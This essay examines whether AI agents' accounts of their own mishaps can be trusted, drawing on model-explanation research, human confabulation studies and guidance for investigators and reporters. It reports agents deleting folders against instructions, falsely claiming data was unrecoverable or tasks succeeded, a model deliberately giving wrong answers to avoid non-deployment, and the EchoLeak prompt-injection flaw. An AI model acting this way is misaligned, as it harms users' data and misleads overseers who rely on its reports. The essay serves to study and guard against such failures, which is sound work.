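The first rule is right a quarter of the time and the detailed rule is right every time. Explanation training rewards rules that fit the model's responses without changing those responses, so the model would move towards the detailed rule. Behaviour training keeps the stated rule fixed and rewards responses that fit it, so the model would start refusing to help with the filing cabinet. Both methods make the rule and the behaviour agree, but only explanation training makes the model's account of its original behaviour more accurate.

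A model can also score well with a rule so vague that almost any response fits it. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards answering everything with "be safe". To prevent this, the researchers required each rule to name what the model would and wouldn't produce, and under what conditions. They also had copies of the model judge whether responses fit the rule from conflicting ethical standpoints, since these judges should disagree about a vague rule.

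They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Google's Gemini read each stated rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these before explanation training and 92% after. It still complied with 99% of the requests that its stated rules allowed. On the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used, the rules' score rose from −9%, meaning they were slightly misleading, to 81%.

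Behaviour training raised the refusal figure only to 62%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The researchers call this a small shift, but users might disagree.

Some of these gains carried over to behaviour outside the training. The researchers had left out two of the ten kinds of request, hate speech and requests involving vulnerable audiences, and agreement between rules and responses rose for those too. But the same kind of jury that had supplied the reward also measured this agreement.

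In a cleaner test, the researchers trained a model to simulate flips of 100 coins, each with its own bias, and asked it to state each coin's chance of heads. For ten coins left out of the consistency training, the match between stated and simulated frequencies rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model given the correct biases of all the other coins reached 0.62 on the same ten.

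Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because it can reward a rule only for matching responses that occur during training. Accidental deletions may well be too rare to occur then.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report their tendencies as numbers. Like Atkinson and colleagues in the later study of fictional characters, they gave models randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight Macbeth gives to the ceiling height of a flat. Two versions of GPT-4o reported these preferences fairly well before any training in reporting, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights they stated and the weights behind their choices. The researchers then trained them to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

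Reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models improved by a similar amount, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is good evidence that training in self-description carries over to new cases, though every case involved choosing between two options with five listed features. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting.

Models can also learn to predict their own answers. In *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024), models without this training did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, they predicted their answers better, even on unfamiliar sets of questions.

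A model may correctly predict its own output without observing itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model also learned to answer "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was never in its training. Associating each question with its word would be enough to do this.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes introspection adapters, add-on modules that get a model to report how later training changed its behaviour. These reports, too, are about general tendencies. A company could use an accurate adapter to learn that retraining had made its agent careless with files, but not to learn why the agent deleted a particular folder.

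### Explaining one past act

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the training method that comes closest to explaining a single decision. They ran Qwen3-8B on exam questions with and without planted hints, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

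On new questions, the trained copy's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The method also avoids much of the problem with persuasion, because it checks explanations against the results of re-running the model and gives no reward to false ones, however convincing.

When Belinda Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to explain Qwen's decisions in the same way, it was right only 58.1% of the time. They take the gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But some of the gap may be due to how similar the explaining model is to the one it explains. In another of their tests, an older Llama model described a newer one's internal features about as well as a copy of the newer one did, while less similar models did worse.

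The experiment also made the task easier by asking about the hint, the one thing that might have changed the answer. After a mishap, an investigator wouldn't know what to ask about. The researchers warn that in high-stakes cases even the trained models' reports "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques".

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tried to train self-observation directly. They injected a concept into the hidden states of one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to identify that sentence. The average accuracy of the smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance was 10%. A model with 8 billion parameters improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%.

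Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to an untrained task, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's score on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would give 50%, so on average the training only brought the model up to chance. The version that was best at locating sentences scored 47.8%. They leave open whether the training helps with states that arise naturally, such as the mistaken belief that a folder is a copy.

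A model trained to confess may report an act correctly but leave out the reason for it. In one test, OpenAI tells the model that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, to see whether it gives wrong answers on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the threshold.

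The researchers also had another model judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, it judged less accurately from the confession than from the chain of thought. Confessions were designed to report broken instructions, not influences. Someone investigating a deletion needs to know both which instructions the agent broke and what influenced it.

The hint experiment suggests how developers might train agents to explain individual actions. They could resample recorded sessions with one item removed at a time, measure how often the agent still issued a given command, and reward the model for predicting that rate. This would take a lot of compute, and the model would still have to learn which items to suspect, but the grader could check each stated cause against experimental results.

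## People also invent reasons for what they did, so is an agent's account any worse?

Researchers hold agents to a standard that people often fail to meet. A driver who hits a parked car may sincerely blame the low sun when the real cause was a glance at the radio. Courts still hear such witnesses, and air-accident investigators interview pilots even when they have the flight recorder. People can't observe their own neurons, and like agents, they learn from others what counts as a good reason. So it seems unfair to dismiss an agent's account because the agent may have made up its reasons.

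In psychology, confabulation means giving a false or ungrounded account without intending to deceive. The term comes from psychiatry, but healthy people confabulate too.

### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

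In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Memorising the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave each of eight expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. Models do much the same when they follow a planted hint and then give some other reason for their answer.

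According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked why they did something judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember how they decided. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the cause as accurately as they can. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. People who had not read an application guessed how such details would affect a rating.

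For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to defend choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those they mentioned afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found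 the explanations for swapped faces just as confident and detailed as the others. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

Split-brain patients provide the clearest case of people explaining an action without access to its cause. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he picked out matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel. The left half also controlled his speech, and it hadn't seen the snow. When the researchers asked about the shovel, he explained that you need one to clean out the chicken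 shed.

An agent whose software has discarded its reasoning is in a similar position, because it can read what it did but not the thoughts that led to it. A few brain-surgery patients are enough to show that a fluent explanation doesn't require access to the cause, but not how often healthy people explain themselves this way.

### When people's accounts are better

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they admit they predicted the effects no better than their participants did. They also concede that some people may have denied a silly-sounding cause to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show accurate reports are impossible. In the job-application study, each correlation was based on averages for only five details. Averages can also hide what an individual knew about her own judgement, and critics who reanalysed the study found evidence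 that participants had some access to their reasons.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly recall that she compared the weave of the four pairs and chose the last, without realising that she would have chosen whichever pair came last. Her account would be accurate but incomplete, and after a mishap the missing part may be what an investigator most needs.

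People may also have more insight into everyday choices than the stocking study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared each description with a computational model of the person's choices. Morris presents the work as a challenge to the view that people have little insight into how they decide.

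Recent work has weakened the evidence for choice blindness too. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the task with 64 people. When asked afterwards, people identified 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they commented, which suggests surprise. In the first of two experiments, ten people never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture anyway.

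Some people who seem to confabulate are therefore knowingly going along with the experimenter, which is closer to sycophancy. But most of the 135 cases involved colour photographs. With faces, which Johansson and colleagues used, people later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't mentioned. They may have noticed more at the time, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. However, a Lund University thesis by Vogel reports that people can miss false feedback even when told to look for it.

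How an interviewer asks also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 people. After most of the swaps, they just asked for reasons. After the others, they left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the person back through the choice, asking "how" and never "why". People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with this guidance and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. However, the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, and half an hour spent picturing one face would help anyone notice a different one. Detecting a swap also doesn't prove that the person's reasons for the original choice were correct.

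The timing of a report also matters. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give while working on a task, but were much more cautious about the answers people give when asked for their reasons later. An agent's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent of thinking aloud, though it too can leave out what drove a decision.

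### Similar tests on people and models

Models do no worse than people on some of these tests. In Wu's experiment, which resembles a choice-blindness test, models that had written down their reasons accepted a false claim about their own choice in at most a third of trials. People in the original face experiment did not object to 87% of swaps at the time. The models had an easier task, though, because their actual choice was still in their input, while the people had to remember a face.

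Nisbett and Wilson would count a correct report as awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. The readers of the job application were no more accurate than observers. On much the same test, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage, though the advantage may not come from self-observation.

There is little evidence that people explain a quick choice under a hidden influence any better than models do, so the objection is right on that point. An agent's account is still weaker than a person's, mainly because a human witness can offer more than an explanation of the choice.

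### What a human witness can offer

A person who was present at an accident usually remembers things that no device recorded. A pilot may recall a smell of burning, or a remark in the corridor before the flight. But most of what an agent can report is already in its transcript, and nobody has shown that a model can use its hidden states to add anything about a decision it made many steps earlier.

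The human witness is also the person who acted, whereas the model that answers for an agent may not be the one that made the deletion. If it isn't, its account of the reasons for the deletion is second-hand.

If a witness says on Monday that the light was red and on Friday that it was green, lawyers can make the witness explain the change. Separate copies of one agent session can also give opposite answers to the same question, as Mythos 5's did, but no copy can be asked to explain a change because none has contradicted its own earlier statement.

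People usually care whether they are believed. Someone who lies under oath can go to prison, and a colleague who gives careless accounts loses the trust of people they will meet again. This encourages accuracy, though it also gives a guilty person a reason to lie. An agent faces no such consequences once its session ends. The nearest equivalent is training that rewards honest reports, but that training happens before the mishap and does not penalize the agent for a false account of it.

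In other respects an agent is easier to examine than a person. Its transcript may be complete, and a saved copy doesn't change, whereas Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped with time. *This is the person you selected* (2014) shows the value of such a record with a criminal case that appears to involve choice blindness in an eyewitness identification. The miscommunication was discovered only at the appeal two years later, when the defendant's solicitor reviewed the identification tapes. An agent's software can keep a similar record of every step.

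An investigator can also return an agent to the same point and ask the same question a hundred times, whereas a person would remember having been asked before. If the agent's answers vary a lot, the account depends heavily on chance. Agreement proves less, because the answers all come from one model and can repeat the same error. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 every time without ever having done it.

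### Testimony and instrument readings

In philosophy, a speaker gives testimony whenever they tell someone that something is so, not only in court. The listener may then believe it on the speaker's word. According to the philosopher Richard Moran, the speaker takes responsibility for the statement's truth, which makes telling different from merely supplying evidence. For the listener to learn something this way, the speaker must also be in a position to know it.

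Suppose a man with slurred speech says he hasn't been drinking. A listener who treats the slurring as evidence, instead of just taking his word for it, will probably conclude that he isn't sober.

An agent can learn what it did from its transcript, but so can anyone else who reads it. The agent is much less able to know why it did it. Some philosophers and scientists credit models with a little self-knowledge. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan argued in 2025 that a model introspects in a minimal sense if it correctly works out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But a model could do this by noticing how odd its own text is, and another reader could do the same. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and his colleague Kyle Mahowald credit models with little more than the ability to notice a disturbance in their hidden states. Neither ability would let an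 agent know why it deleted a folder.

A clearer difference is that an agent does not vouch for its answer as a person does. An agent can write "I take full responsibility", but nobody can hold it to those words, and another run from the same point might produce a denial. This is easy to forget in conversation. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, point out that people by default assume that whoever they are talking to cares about the truth, and that a chatbot's "apologies" strengthen this impression.

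Pantsar and Fabry also object to calling chatbot mistakes confabulation. In people, they argue, confabulation involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, or trying to make sense of oneself, and there is no evidence that chatbots do either. They would rather use plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". (In the abstract of the later journal version, Pantsar and Fabry mention only the metaphors of hallucinating and bullshitting.)

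Their argument concerns chatbots' factual mistakes and is less convincing for agents, which often do have a record of their own past actions. "Confabulation" is also useful for distinguishing an invented reason from a lie. But when applied to a patient, the word suggests that something has broken down, which would be misleading here because a model produces true and false explanations by the same process.

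A statement can be useful evidence even if nobody vouches for it. A thermometer doesn't vouch for its reading, which is evidence because it would have been different at a different temperature. Let *R* be an agent's report and *C* the cause it names. The report supports that cause if

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \text{not } C)} > 1$$

If an agent blames panic for every deletion, the probability that it reports panic is 1 whether or not panic was the cause, so the report is no evidence of panic. Suppose instead that it says "I thought the folder was a copy" in 60% of cases where that mistake was the cause and in 15% of cases where it wasn't. The report is then four times as likely when it is true as when it is false, which makes it useful evidence.

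Hao and colleagues planted a reason in models and then asked about it, which is roughly like checking a thermometer in melting ice, where the temperature is known. But the disclosure rates they measured give only the numerator of the ratio. The denominator would require knowing how often the same models name that reason when nobody has planted it. A ratio measured with one calm question also may not hold when a furious user asks.

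Like the slurred voice, the answer may also be evidence of something other than what it states. The distress ratings in Szeider's experiment were useless as a measure of progress on the task, but they showed how strongly the models responded to the surrounding wording.

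## How should investigators and reporters use an agent's account?

Suppose an agent deletes a folder its user had told it to leave alone, and the log fits two causes equally well. The agent may have misread a path and meant to delete something else, or it may have disregarded the instruction. When the investigator asks why, the agent answers, "I ignored your instruction."

An agent inclined to apologise might say that in either case. Let the probability of this answer be 0.8 if the agent misread the path and 0.9 if it disregarded the instruction (these are invented figures, like the others in this example). Then

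$$P(\text{disregarded}\mid\text{answer}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The confession sounds decisive, but it moves the probability only from 50% to about 53%.

Suppose that instead of asking the agent, the investigator re-runs the session from just before the deletion with an unambiguous path, and the agent deletes the folder anyway. If that result is eight times as likely when the agent disregards instructions as when it misreads paths, the probability that it disregarded instructions rises from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. Adding the confession raises it to 90%, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent.

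The more often a model confesses to things it didn't do, the weaker its confessions are as evidence. *Did you lie?* reported that Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to some habits 20% of the time. At that rate, even if a model always confesses when guilty, it is at most five times as likely to confess when guilty as when innocent. If the false confession rate is 2.5%, it is at most 40 times as likely.

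### When an agent's account helps

Agents can help find a fault when they have a record to work from. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems in which several agents share a job. In one system, twelve agents imitated a trading firm. In each session the researchers planted one fault, such as a news analyst that invented a corporate scandal. Each agent then voted privately on which of 15 components had caused the failure.

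In one version, the agents voted straight from the session log. In another, each agent first wrote an assessment of its own conduct and that of the other agents. When the agents ran on GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, the group identified the faulty component in 37% of sessions without the assessments and 67% with them. The average vote without assessments named 7.6 components, about half the system. When agents wrote assessments first, more than half the votes named no component, and nearly all the others were right. Much of the gain seems to have come from agents no longer guessing when they had nothing to report.

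The agents could diagnose the fault from a record, without remembering their original decisions. The software gave each one the part of the session log that concerned it and a prompt to check its own output against the data it had received. A model that had never taken part could do the same check. One outside model read the whole log and found the fault in 40% of sessions. But the agents had twelve votes to its single reading and used about 19 times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show that having taken part helps. Twelve outside models given the same extracts would be a fairer comparison.

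The assessments led to a significant gain in only three of nine combinations of model and test. On 121 cases with short logs, none of the three models tested improved significantly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 83% of the trading faults from the log alone and 85% with the assessments.

When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy on the trading task fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. The trading data included financial results dated later than the session, which was harmless, but most assessments mentioned it. With DeepSeek, the agents then added the analyst who handled those results to their votes, and the group usually blamed that analyst instead of the real culprit. An investigator who consults several models should therefore collect every model's opinion before showing any model the others' opinions.

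### Scoring a diagnosis by its results

The POIROT researchers could mark the votes because they had planted the faults. After a real mishap there is no answer key, but an investigator can test whether a diagnosis works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this into a benchmark, using agents that handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. A diagnosis goes through four stages:

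1. A model reads the complete record of a failed run. It names one step and one action that the agent should have taken there instead.
2. Software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues alone, five times over.
4. The software repeats the process with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score is

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with new action} - \text{success rate with original action}$$

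The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the software repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded without any diagnosis.

Thirteen models tried to diagnose 62 failures, and all of them failed on the same five. Scores ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, with xAI's Grok 4.7 scoring highest. No difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

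One failed run shows why the test is useful. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier, which made the outcome worse. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original action.

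A diagnosis can also change when it is repeated. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step in only 74% of them. A repair that works also may not identify the root cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue the run, but someone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know about step 5.

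### A procedure for questioning an agent

An investigator can combine these methods in six steps. If data is missing, the last one can't wait for the others.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Save the log before asking anything | Actions the agent omits or misreports | Motives, and actions the log doesn't cover |
| Ask for checkable facts, not motives | False statements about commands, times and results | Why the agent acted |
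| Ask neutrally and repeatedly, in fresh copies of the session | Answers that depend on wording or chance | An error the agent repeats every time |
| Put the same transcript to another model | Mistakes the agent glosses over | Mistakes both models make |
| Test each claimed cause by replay | Stated causes that made no difference | Causes nobody thought of testing |
| Check every claim about recovery | False claims that data is lost, or safe | Damage nobody has looked for |

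Before questioning the agent, the investigator should copy the log, the transcript and the affected files, then cut off the agent's access. A question adds text to the context, which may prompt the software to summarise older material. It may also lead an agent that still has its tools to start repairing things.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what else an inquiry needs:

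- **Activity logs:** the system prompt, the user's requests, any outside text the agent read, its reasoning, and its actions and their results, all with times.
- **System details:** the exact version of the model and the software around it, the settings, and a history of recent changes.
- **Tool details:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what state the tool was in, and any errors it returned.

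Some of this evidence disappears quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers.

When records are missing, investigators may be unable to tell why an agent failed. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have recognised the attacker's as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults would need different corrections, and the public information doesn't settle which one occurred.

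The best log is one the agent can't alter. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes software that separately records an agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes, then compares them with the agent's own record. This comparison can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its command specified Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it can't recover the agent's motive.

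Investigators should ask an agent for facts they can look up before asking about its motives. For example, they can ask "Which command removed the folder, and when?" or "What did you check before running it? Quote the output." Requiring similarly specific answers reduced false reports in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 100 tasks where a tool had already failed, for example because a file was missing. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of replies. An instruction to be transparent cut this to 9.3%, and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%.

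The format came with its own rules, so the experiment can't show which part helped. Every task had also failed, so a model that always reported failure would have made no false claims of success. Still, the format takes almost no effort to use, and an empty evidence field is easy to notice.

Questions about general habits are much less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct reports of how they would behave correlated at only 0.04 with their behaviour and understated harmful conduct. An agent's past logs are therefore a better source than its own answer on whether it often deletes things without checking.

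A neutral question such as "What happened to the `reports` folder after 2 p.m.?" is better than "Why did you ignore me and delete my work?", because the second already assumes what the agent did. The question should also allow "I don't know" as an answer. Zhu and colleagues found false claims of success in 85% of ordinary replies from their first three models when the scenario forced a choice, and almost none in the neutral scenarios. The scenarios also differed in content, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

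Investigators should put each question to a separate copy of the saved session, as Anthropic did with its follow-up questions, so that one answer can't shape the next. Repeating a question measures how stable the answer is, but the repeated answers aren't independent evidence. In the example of the disregarded instruction, someone who treated ten confessions as independent would raise the probability from 50% to 76%. But once the investigator knows how often the agent confesses in that session, further confessions add no evidence.

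Investigators can also test the agent's confessions by asking another copy of it about something the log shows the agent didn't do. If the copy confesses to that too, the agent's other confessions deserve little weight.

A second reader can help, because an agent asked a calm question can be too lenient towards itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models often judged an action more favourably in a follow-up question than when the user presented the same action in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in a follow-up. The difference depended on whether the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn. Merely telling a model that it had written the material had little effect.

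In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with errors in reasoning. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check the work. They then repeated the test with the same statement also shown as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 settings, the most effective of these labels made the model significantly more likely to reject the statement explicitly, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

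The transcript should go into a new conversation as a document, without the agent's later explanation and preferably with a different model. If the second model gives the same reason, the agent may have inferred its reason from the text, as any reader could. If the reasons differ, there are two possible causes to test. Neither experiment used sessions as long as a working agent's, and in sessions that long the second model may also overlook things.

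If the agent names a cause that the investigator can change, such as a folder's name or an error message, the investigator can test it by resampling, as Anthropic did in its investigation. The investigator should restore both the files and the transcript to their earlier state, and work in an isolated copy of the system. A small number of runs can easily miss a rare failure. For example, an agent that deletes a folder in 1% of runs has about an 82% chance of leaving it alone in all of 20 runs.

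The restored copy may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored a test system from 24 saved states. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when simulated tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common, because the saved states left out the position of a random-number generator. The test used no language model and the final outcomes were the same, but an agent's saved state can be incomplete in the same way. Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the session unedited and check that it behaves like the original.

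Many users can't rewind a commercial agent to the point before the mishap, but they can build a dummy folder with the same names and links and give the same instruction in several new sessions. This test is weaker because it leaves out the context that had built up in the original session, but it may expose a faulty command or a misleading path.

**Recovery.** Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback that worked, so a user who is told that recovery is impossible should check the documentation, the backup service and the vendor. The user should first stop writing to the affected disk and copy what remains, since a restore can discard newer work. If the agent later says that everything is back, the user should check by counting the records and opening some of the files.

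### Reporting what an agent said

A reporter usually has the agent's words and little else. The story should present those words as a model's output in response to a question. Verbs like "answered" and "wrote" do this, while "admitted", "confessed" and "revealed" imply that the statement is true.

| Presents the answer as a finding | Presents it as output |
|---|---|
| The AI panicked and deleted the database. | The agent deleted the database. When Lemkin asked why, it answered that it had "panicked". No record confirms this. |
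| The AI admitted breaking a code freeze. | Lemkin asked the agent whether it had acted without permission during the freeze, and it answered that it had. |
| The AI's logs confirmed that the data was gone for good. | The agent wrote in the chat that nobody could restore the data. A rollback later restored it. |
| Claude lost a professor's notes through carelessness. | Claude deleted the notes and blamed its "own carelessness". The cause is unknown. |

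The better versions are longer, mostly because they include the question or the result of a check. If a headline has room for only one, the check is more useful. A story should also name the product and model version, and say whether anyone compared the answer with a log. Reporters can use the list from Ezell and colleagues to ask the vendor what the agent had permission to do, what its instructions were, and whether the log still exists. The vendor's answers, including any refusals, are worth publishing because public incident databases draw heavily on news reports and seldom contain these details.

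The word "because" needs particular care. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it, so a claim that an agent failed because of an earlier event needs a replay or a method validated by replays. A reporter can ask the company whether it has run a replay. If it hasn't, but the log shows the empty queries, the reporter can accurately write that the agent deleted the database after its queries came back empty, but not that it did so because they came back empty.

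The same care applies when a company passes on its model's account. A reporter covering Anthropic's July explanation of the cybersecurity incidents could have asked how the company knew what its models believed, and printed the answer beside the claim.
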